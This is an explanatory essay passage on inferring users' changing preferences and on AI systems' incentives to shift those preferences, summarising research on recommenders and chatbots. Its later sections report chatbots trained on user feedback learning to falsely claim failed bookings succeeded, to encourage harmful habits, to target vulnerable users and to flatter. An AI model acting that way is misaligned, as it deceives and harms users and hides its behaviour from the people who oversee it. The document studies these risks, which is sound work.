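The full model also lets a user's interest in particular kinds of film change over time.

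Suppose Alice rates five dishes one Tuesday, all half a point lower than usual. The model attributes the drop to the day and leaves its estimate of her taste for each dish unchanged. If she had rated only ramen, the data wouldn't show whether she was in a bad mood or had come to like ramen less. According to the notes, the day effects noticeably improved accuracy. They help mainly with interpreting past ratings, since nobody knows next Tuesday's effect in advance.

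Some changes in the data don't reflect a change in anybody's taste. Lecture slides from UCSD mention a redesigned interface, a girlfriend who starts using the same account, and a user who watches all 144 episodes of *Buffy* in a week and then returns to normal. A system that simply favours recent data would treat all of these as changes in the account holder's taste.

### Lasting goals with changing weights

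Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, developed a method for studying mice, whose thirst, tiredness and curiosity vary during an experiment. They assume that an animal has a few goals. Each goal has a map that gives every place a fixed value, and a weight that changes over time:

reward of a place at time t = (weight of goal 1 at t × value on map 1) + (weight of goal 2 at t × value on map 2) + …

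The weights are a hidden preference state, which an observer has to infer from the animal's movements. Each weight equals its previous value plus a small random change. The algorithm starts with random maps and weights. It adjusts the maps to make the recorded movements more probable, then adjusts the weights with a penalty for large jumps, and repeats both adjustments until the estimates settle.

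Alice's goals might be health and comfort. If she starts to care more about health, her old orders remain useful, because they still show how comforting she finds each dish.

The restrictions greatly reduce how much the algorithm has to learn. In a simulated grid of 25 squares with 50 time steps, learning a separate reward for each square at each step would require 1,250 numbers, while two maps and their weights require 150. Ashwood and colleagues accurately recovered the true maps and weights from 160 simulated runs. When they applied the method to thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations, it produced one map centred on the water and another centred on the way home.

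This approach relies on repetition, since the model assumes that the weights follow the same course in every run. A mouse made over a hundred trips through the maze in one night, but Alice lives through each year only once. Her assistant would have to combine her data with other people's, or assume that her priorities change very slowly.

### Looking for abrupt breaks

Some preferences change suddenly. If Alice becomes vegetarian overnight, a model of gradual drift would keep recommending meat for weeks, though gradually less of it. A change-point model instead assumes that preferences stay constant for a while and then switch.

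The assistant can detect a large switch sooner than a small one. Suppose it knows Alice's old and new chances of choosing noodles, but not whether she has switched. If her chance falls from 90% to 10%, two evenings of her choices are typically enough to favour a switch by 20 to 1. If it falls from 70% to 50%, this takes about 34 evenings.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation of behaviour with the fewest switches between reward functions. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, extending each period for as long as a single reward function can explain the behaviour, then starting a new period. If the observer knows the exact probability of every action, the algorithm provably finds the smallest possible number of switches.

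When the record of behaviour is limited, the algorithm needs a huge amount of data. The researchers simulated a grid of 25 squares in which the reward function switched five times in 50 steps. The algorithm found about one switch on average with 200,000 runs and 3.5 with a million, and it took eight million to find all five every time. It is designed to choose the simpler explanation when the data are unclear, so a less cautious algorithm might need fewer runs. But the researchers also gave it the exact rule the simulated agent used to turn rewards into actions, which Alice's assistant would not have.

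Studies of animals give some support to models in which preferences switch suddenly. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) introduces a method that models an animal as moving between separate goals. The method predicted behaviour better than earlier ones on several datasets, and the paper concludes that steps describe these changes better than a smooth curve. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke et al. (2025) also model the effect of an animal's past decisions on its current ones, and report that this improved the results. It's unclear how far these findings apply to people over years, because a mouse's changes of goal during a night in a maze are closer to passing states than to lasting changes of taste.

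### Correcting for errors and asking again

Another approach treats unexpected choices as mistakes. If Alice gives the wrong answer a known fraction e of the time, the assistant can estimate her error-free choices:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

For example, if she picks noodles 74% of the time and e is 10%, the true share is 80%. Son and colleagues cite a version of DPO that corrects for wrong answers in the training data, provided the designer knows how common they are.

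This correction is risky if preferences drift. Alice chose noodles on 80 of her 100 evenings. If the designer assumes an error rate of 20%, the formula gives (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 100%. The assistant concludes that she always wants noodles, even though she ordered curry on each of the last 20 evenings. Random mistakes would not all fall in the last 20 evenings, so the order of her choices shows that the assumption is wrong. The formula doesn't use the order.

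An assistant could keep two estimates of Alice's preferences, one that discounts old data quickly and one that discounts it slowly, and ask her when the two differ. One question could save weeks of guessing, but a single answer may be unreliable, so the assistant might ask again later, as Keswani and colleagues did in the kidney study.

### People who are still learning what they like

Alice may still be finding out what she enjoys, so her choices can change while her tastes stay the same.

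*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how an assistant can help someone who is still learning what she likes. A multi-armed bandit is a set of slot machines with unknown payouts, and the player divides their time between trying new machines and playing the best one so far. In the assistive version, Alice requests a restaurant, but the assistant decides where to order from. She eats the meal and learns how much she likes it, while the assistant sees only her requests.

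If Alice knows her favourite and sometimes asks for something else by mistake, the assistant can order whatever she has requested most often. On average, it will make a limited number of mistakes, however long it runs. If she is still learning, the same rule can fail permanently. Suppose she would prefer the Georgian restaurant to the noodle bar, but her first Georgian meal happens to be bad. She asks for noodles from then on, the assistant keeps ordering them, and she never learns that she was unlucky. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen if she always requests the option that has been best so far.

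The assistant can avoid this by occasionally ordering from every restaurant, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise ordering what she requests most. This eventually leads to her favourite, as long as she most often requests the restaurant with the best average so far.

A worse learner can be easier to help than a better one. Suppose Alice asks for the same restaurant again after a good meal and a random different one after a bad meal. On her own, she would leave even her favourite whenever it disappointed her. But the assistant can tell from her requests whether she enjoyed each meal, so it can choose as well as if it observed her enjoyment directly. In simulations with four restaurants and 50 meals, Alice and the assistant averaged 3.5 fewer good meals than they would have had by always ordering from the best restaurant. The best strategy without help averaged 3.2 fewer.

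The simulations also cover cases where the assistant is wrong about how a person learns. The table gives the average number of good meals gained or lost through the assistant's help.

| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the person usually picks the best so far | Assistant assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
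| Stays after a good meal, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Picks options according to their chance of being best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be very good, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed people already knew what they liked usually left them worse off than having no assistant. Giving it a rough model of how people learn was enough to benefit everyone except the nearly optimal learner, who had little to gain. However, all the people were simulated, and their true tastes never changed. An assistant for a real person would have to distinguish between the person learning their tastes and those tastes changing, and its own choices would affect both.

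### Assistants with long histories

A chatbot may not need retraining to follow a change in a user's preferences, because it can read the conversation in which the user announced the change. But the conversation also contains the old preference, possibly many times. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) argues that language models attend too much to this history and so keep acting on outdated information.

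Liao tested this on conversations of at least about 1,700 tokens (a few pages), spread over several sessions. For training, he paired replies that fit the user's current situation with replies that fit an earlier one. His method gives recent turns more weight in training and reduces the model's attention to older ones. An AI judge compared its replies with those of other methods. Liao reports that his method resolved conflicts between old and new information best, while ordinary DPO struggled to do so without making the model worse at predicting text in general.

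The simplest version multiplies attention to each turn by exp(−0.5 × turns ago / 8) before the model rescales it. This factor is 0.61 for a turn 8 turns back and less than 0.01 for one 80 turns back. Reducing attention to old turns helps when a user has changed plans, but it would be dangerous if the user had mentioned a nut allergy long ago. The design exempts the opening instructions, so a designer could record such facts there, and Liao reports that the model still recalled old facts well in separate tests.

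A more flexible version forgets faster when the latest message closely resembles an earlier one, because corrections often repeat the original wording. "I don't love ramen" resembles "I love ramen", but so does "I really love ramen", which gives no reason to forget anything.

One of Liao's examples also shows why the latest message shouldn't always replace an old preference. A user who said they love spicy food now has a stomach ache. The assistant should recommend something mild tonight, but the user will probably want spicy food again next week. The experiments used small models (3.8 and 7 billion parameters) and histories that are short by the standards of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about how a current assistant would handle ten years of Alice's messages.

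### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

All these methods need a rule that connects what Alice wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this rule a planner. It turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They ask whether an observer could work out both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

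Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify someone's preferences. Suppose Alice always orders a burger instead of a salad. She may prefer burgers and be good at getting what she wants. She may prefer salad and always do the opposite of what would satisfy her. Or she may have no preference and order burgers out of habit. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. In fact, for any reward function, some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) would produce the same orders. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions will be at least half the worst possible loss.

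Choosing the simplest explanation, as Occam's razor recommends, does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Given a program for Alice's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add "and she wants to do exactly this". A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify each of her biases, such as how much an irrelevant number affects the price she would pay for chocolate. Simplicity therefore favours the explanation in which she never makes a mistake, along with others that are just as unhelpful.

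The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. But preferring simpler explanations would fail even if the conjecture were false. One can turn any explanation into its opposite by reversing the reward function and having the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives. This adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot determine whether Alice loves or hates burgers.

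Time adds a third unknown, because both Alice's wants and her mistakes may change. If her reward function can differ every evening, any history of orders is consistent with perfect rationality, since she may have wanted whatever she ordered each night. A fixed reward function with changing mistakes fits the same history equally well. Knowing the planner and the behaviour exactly doesn't solve the problem either. In the 25-square grid with 50 steps, the equations that Shehab and colleagues use still leave 1,250 numbers undetermined.

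### Whether modest assumptions can help

People constantly judge what others want and where others go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, and suggest building similar assumptions into AI systems. An assistant could also run experiments and use what people say about their reasons.

Assumptions can narrow the possible explanations. *Efficient Inference For Inverse Reinforcement Learning And Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that behaviour determines the reward function if people choose according to a particular probability formula and the researcher fixes a reference point for the rewards. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), a robot can correct for a person's risk aversion if it has an accurate model of it.

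But a single answer can still be wrong. Chan and colleagues had an observer estimate simulated people's tastes from five choices. The observer assumed that the people already knew what they liked. For three of the five kinds of learner, it rated the true tastes as less plausible after seeing the choices than before.

More data can test some assumptions but not others. Models of gradual drift and models of sudden switches make different predictions, so researchers can compare them on new behaviour, as they did with animals. But if two explanations both predict that Alice will order a burger, seeing her order more burgers won't show which one is right.

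If a user says of the burgers she orders, "I keep ordering these and regretting it", the assistant has good reason to think that the orders don't reflect all she wants. Speaking is also behaviour, so the assistant has to assume that she is usually sincere and has some insight into herself. That is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, and people rely on it every day. It can fail in particular cases, for example if her doctor is listening and she claims a regret she doesn't feel.

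Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, also called Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his cards are better. The two goals are opposites but lead to the same move. If an observer could see that she was calculating the odds from the cards, the first explanation would be more likely. To see this in a human brain, the observer would first have to know which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

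Brain measurements such as dopamine levels are still far from a direct record of what an animal wants. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares rewards inferred from the movements of freely exploring mice with their dopamine levels, and finds a correlation of about 0.3. This suggests that the inferred rewards correspond to something real in the animal, but each measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

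Experiments are more practical for a dinner assistant. In the earlier example, Alice planned on Monday to have salad on Friday, then ordered a burger when Friday came. Over several months, the assistant could ask her to choose dinner either four days or an hour ahead, at random. If she picks salad whenever she chooses days ahead and a burger whenever dinner is close, a drifting taste is a poor explanation, because her taste would have to switch back and forth in step with a random schedule. This pattern would be good evidence that the delay causes the reversal, but it wouldn't show whether her mistake is the plan or the burger.

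## When the learner can change what it is learning

Alice's assistant observes her tastes and also decides what she eats, and people often come to like what they eat regularly. If its designers reward it for her satisfaction, it can increase its reward by finding food she likes or by changing her taste to match the food available. If good burgers were available every night and good Georgian food only one night in three, an assistant that turned Alice into a burger lover would get better ratings than one that served her current taste.

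Some preferences are easier to satisfy because there is more to offer the people who hold them. Others are more rewarding to the learner because they are stronger or make people more predictable.

A system can also accidentally change what people choose, without being rewarded for the change. Designers can often fix this with better data. An influence incentive remains even with perfect data, because it comes from the system's goal. Intended manipulation is a third case, in which somebody aims to cause the change. For example, a snack company might pay the assistant's maker to give Alice a craving for crisps.

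### Accidental feedback loops

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated an accidental feedback loop. Each simulated community had 100 users with fixed preferences. In every round, each user saw a ranked list and picked one item. Because people tend to choose from the top of a list, the simulation multiplied each item's appeal by its rank to the power of −0.8, so an item in tenth place kept 16% of its appeal.

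Suppose Alice would value her favourite dish at 10, but it is tenth on the list. That position reduces its appeal to 1.6, so she orders a dish from the top of the list that is worth 2 to her. The recommender records her order as evidence of her taste and ranks similar dishes higher next time.

The team compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained every round on all the data so far. Retraining made users behave more alike without making them better off, and the users who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose behaviour converged most. Some convergence is harmless, since people with similar tastes should receive similar recommendations. But *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on software for such simulations, points out that users converged more than they would have if everyone had received the items that suited them best.

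The recommenders in this simulation learned from data that mixed users' tastes with the effects of earlier recommendations. Users' tastes never changed, and the recommenders were not rewarded for making people alike.

### A model of preferences that the system can change

To describe influence incentives, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and a reward function. Their extension, the Dynamic Reward MDP or DR-MDP, has five parts:

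M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the outside world, such as which restaurants are open.
- Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in. Each one, θ, includes everything that affects their judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s with the person in state of mind θ, leads to s′ and θ′.
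- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for a step, as the person would judge it in state of mind θ.

In this model, a person in any state of mind can judge any step. Once Alice loves burgers, she has an opinion about last year's salads, and Alice today has an opinion about a future full of burgers. So telling the system to maximise reward is not enough, because the designer also has to specify which state of mind to use when judging each step.

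One could treat Alice's state of mind as part of the world's state and use a single reward function that depends on it. But the most natural reading of such a function is that it scores each moment by how she judges it at the time. Scoring moments this way is itself a choice, and Carroll and colleagues think it is often a bad one.

To say that the system influenced Alice, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues define the natural reward evolution as the way the person's reward function would develop if the system never did anything. Because chance may play a part, this is a probability distribution over sequences of states of mind:

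P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | the system does nothing)

A strategy influences the person if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates an influence incentive if every strategy that is best for that objective influences the person. If some equally good strategy lets Alice's tastes develop naturally, the objective creates no incentive in this sense.

This definition concerns the best strategies, which a trained system may never find. It also covers influence that is only a side effect. For example, a system rewarded only for acting unpredictably would probably change people, though changing them would earn it no reward. Some other researchers use a narrower definition, counting only influence that helps the system earn reward.

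"Doing nothing" can be hard to define for a recommender. It has to show users something, so a designer might compare it with one that shows items at random.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the main example of Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. If it shows him the content, he is a believer at the next step. If it does nothing, he is a sceptic at the next step, whatever he was before. He starts as a sceptic. These are his scores for each action:

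| Bob's state of mind | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose each step counts as Bob judges it at the time. This is the real-time reward objective:

sum from t = 0 to H − 1 of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here H is the horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over a long period have roughly this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

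Bob is still a sceptic at the first step, so showing him the content loses 100 points. He is a believer from the second step on, and each further piece of content earns 100. Over H steps, always showing the content therefore earns 100 × (H − 1) − 100, while doing nothing earns 10 × H. Doing nothing is better over two steps, by 20 to 0. With three steps, always showing the content wins by 100 to 30, and no mixture of the two actions does better. Influencing Bob therefore earns more than doing nothing whenever the horizon is at least three steps.

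The final reward objective scores every step according to the state of mind Bob ends up in. It therefore rewards influencing Bob even when there is only one step, because once he becomes a believer, he approves of the content that converted him.

| Horizon | Do nothing (either objective) | Always show content, real-time reward | Always show content, final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
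| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

The myopic objective considers only the next step, as Bob judges it now. A myopic system leaves Bob alone while he is a sceptic. If he has already become a believer, it keeps showing him conspiracies, because he wants them. (Carroll and colleagues also examine five other objectives, including one that always uses his initial preferences.)

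Adding up Bob's scores assumes that a point means the same to the sceptic as to the believer. The sceptic could argue that conversion is terrible enough to score far below −100, and lower still if it will last longer. But the believer could raise his own scores in response, and nothing in the model determines when the two should stop.

A second example shows more clearly what is wrong with the real-time objective. Before being influenced, a person gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences them. Afterwards, they give 25 points for doing nothing and 20 for influencing them. Both before and after, they would rather the system did nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 10 points, but influencing the person first and then doing nothing earns 25. The system gains only because the person now gives higher scores to everything.

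An influence incentive isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues reuse Bob's four numbers for a fitness app whose user dislikes its nudges when she is tired but welcomes them once she is exercising.

### Why long horizons favour influence

Influencing Bob lowers the reward at the start and raises it at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general theorem about such cases, which covers finite DR-MDPs with two states of mind, no chance events, and no way back to the first state of mind.

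Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited future. Suppose there is a strategy π such that

r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

where ε is a positive number, s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state of the world just after the switch, and the maximum is over all strategies π₀ that never cause the switch. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every strategy that maximises real-time reward influences the person.

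In words, if the system can do better on average with the new preferences than it ever could with the old ones, and it looks far enough ahead, it will score higher by changing them. The advantage grows with every step, so it eventually outweighs any fixed loss from making the change. If changing Alice's taste loses the system 500 points and then gains it one extra point a day, it makes up the loss after 500 days. The theorem therefore doesn't show that influence raises the score over any particular period, and in this example an assistant that plans a week ahead would have no reason to change Alice's taste.

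Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover Bob, who becomes a sceptic again whenever the system stops. It also doesn't apply if the benefits of influence fade. In one of the paper's other examples, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, earns 9 in the third, and then earns one point less in each step than in the one before. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps.

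### Clickbait and short horizons

A system that plans only one step ahead can still have an influence incentive, even though it ignores later gains. Clickbait, for example, earns more clicks now but disappoints readers, who then trust the site less.

Suppose an ordinary story earns 10 points from a trusting reader and clickbait earns 12. After clickbait, the reader is disillusioned and the next story earns only 5. A system that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, because 12 is more than 10. This changes the reader's state of mind, though the system gains nothing from her disillusionment.

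The best plan for a system that looks two steps ahead is to show an ordinary story and then clickbait, which earns 22, while starting with clickbait earns 17. If the system makes a new two-step plan after every story, it will keep postponing the clickbait and never show it.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon can create an incentive for other kinds of influence, such as getting users into a habit that takes weeks to form.

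### Why feedback after the event can reward flattery

People usually rate a chatbot's answer just after reading it, so if the answer has changed their mind, the rating reflects their new view. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to the final reward objective, treating each piece of text the model writes as one step. Flattering the reader, sounding authoritative and leaving out awkward facts can all raise the rating, whether or not the answer is good.

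Suppose Alice asks an assistant whether she should cook duck for the first time for twelve guests. One answer praises her ambition, and the other suggests she practise first. She may well prefer the first answer when she reads it and the second after the party. If she is asked later which answer she prefers, she has a chance to notice bad advice, but the assistant also has more time to influence her judgement.

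The same training also counts as myopic if we treat each whole answer as a single step. Under either description, the system can have an incentive to influence the rater without planning beyond its current answer.

### Simulated recommenders

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary training would lead a recommender to act on an incentive to influence users' preferences. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users' tastes gradually shifted towards those they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near two other points on the circle, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting tastes there.

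They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another, using reinforcement learning, to maximise it over the long term. Then they scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
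|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the immediate one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The immediate recommender shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly.

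In the penalized version, the researchers added the other two scores to the objective. This kept users much closer to their initial tastes but reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the ordinary long-term version. The paper calls this drop slight, but it might matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

A real company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to estimate them from simulated users' past choices. The model correctly ranked the long-term recommenders with and without the penalty, but greatly underestimated the harm from the one without the penalty. It gave that recommender a score of 2.05, when the true score was −1.09, measured by the tastes users would have had under random recommendations.

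The team chose the setting so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The experiment shows that this can happen without anyone programming the system to manipulate people, but it doesn't show how common such settings are.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test with chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they treated the top-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these examples and repeated the process. The chatbot gave only one or two replies in each conversation.

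Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

- Users with problems such as gambling or drinking wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it.
- Users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed. The chatbot learned to say that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of it.
- Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
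- Users asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

The researchers found similar behaviour when they trained Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Only the third setting closely resembles Bob's case. Users there who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings in the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot gained by changing what they did. In the first setting, users already wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to exploit their feedback without needing to change their preferences. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the third setting is also among the less realistic ones.

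The chatbot also learned to treat users differently. In one version of the first setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and notes about each user hinted at whether they were in this group. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give the others appropriate advice. In another version, the only other difference between the two groups was whether their favourite colour was red or blue, and the chatbot learned to use colour to tell them apart. When it had to work out a user's type from the conversation alone, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behaviour and 20% of conversations with those who didn't.

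Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harmful encouragement but improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which made the problem harder to detect. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

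In some tests, the researchers had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. This reasoning usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it often also expressed a willingness to manipulate them. Although this looks like intended manipulation, the researchers draw no firm conclusion about intent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it produced its answer.

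The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The result with 2% of users makes this less of a problem, since it requires only that a few real users would give such feedback. The experiments still provide evidence only about what training can produce, not about what any company's chatbot has learned.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study of 11 language models. The models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did, and in 48% of moral conflicts they supported whichever side the user took.

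One explanation is that people reward agreement. The same paper cites an analysis of preference data collected by the AI company Anthropic, which found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. Citing OpenAI, it also mentions reports that chatbots behaved worse after an update because their training gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

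The exp(reward/β) factor in the formula behind DPO shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. If β is 0.5, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model agrees 54% of the time. If β is 0.25, which lets the model move further from its starting point, it agrees 76% of the time.

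But preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The three benchmarks measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, adopted the user's opinions, or protected the user's self-image. After training on example answers, but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but the average change across all nine was close to zero.

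The earlier stages had larger effects, but in different directions. Training on example answers raised the self-image scores from 41–53% to 75–84% but made all three models less likely to abandon correct answers. One model's score for adopting users' opinions also rose, from 82% to 93%, after a final stage that rewarded it for answers a computer could check, not for pleasing anyone.

These results weaken the case for treating sycophancy as evidence of an influence incentive, because a model can learn to flatter by imitating text, without ever being rewarded for changing anyone's mind. But the results don't show that the incentive is harmless. Yang and colleagues studied models trained on existing sets of compared answers. Training repeatedly on feedback from a chatbot's own users, as Williams and colleagues did, gives a model far more opportunity to learn what pleases each user.

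### Whether deployed systems plan or know enough

There are reasons to doubt that this matters in practice. Carroll and colleagues note that most deployed recommenders optimise only for the next choice. Longer plans may also be hard to learn. When Williams and colleagues tried training chatbots over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. But the experiment used a small model and a simple training method from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current systems.

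However, clickbait and flattery require no long-term planning. A system can also have a longer horizon than its design suggests. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching during the session. The system made one choice at a time, but its prediction depended on everything the user would watch afterwards.

Retraining extends this. The first version of such a system learns which videos lead to long sessions under the existing recommendations, then favours those videos. That changes what people watch later in the session, and the next version learns from the result. Carroll and colleagues show that this cycle works like a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With accurate predictions and an unchanging environment, it would eventually reach the best long-term strategy for the session. Real predictions contain errors and real environments change,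 so it is unknown how close deployed systems come to that strategy.

A system can learn to influence people without a theory of psychology. The chatbot that used favourite colours only needed to vary its behaviour and receive feedback that depended on the result. Lack of information is more of an obstacle when the feedback comes from paid raters, because a model usually has no information about the individual rater and can only learn tricks that work on average. A personal assistant with a memory has much more information about the person who rates it.

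Slow changes in Alice's taste are harder for an assistant to learn to cause if it serves only her, because it sees each one at most once. But a company can train one assistant on the histories of a million customers. If their tastes respond to food in ways similar to Alice's, the assistant could learn from those histories how to change her taste before ordering her first meal.

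## How far AI systems shift what people think and want

An assistant can learn to change people's tastes only if something it does changes them. Researchers have measured how much AI systems influence people, but mostly on politics and rarely on everyday tastes such as food.

Studies have also differed in whether they measured beliefs, attitudes or preferences. A belief is about what is true, for example that the burger contains more salt than the soup. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something, such as a tax on salt. A preference ranks one option over another. These can change separately. For example, an assistant could convince Alice that burgers are saltier than she thought without making her want them any less.

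AI can change beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to each of them. Their belief fell by about 20%. Most newer experiments measure attitudes, and very few measure preferences.

### AI against expert persuaders

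*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

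The team gave the humans many advantages. They ran a tournament with 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive. They also recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them.

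| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

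The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began to arrive in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

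The number of accurate claims was a poorer predictor. People could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. So the experiments show that AI can change people's attitudes, but give no reason to expect those attitudes to become better informed.

The fourth experiment comes closest to measuring a preference, because people had to choose between keeping money and giving it away. They talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the team offered people a new choice about donating and found no detectable effect of either conversation. There is therefore no sign that the AI made a lasting difference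 to how generous people were.

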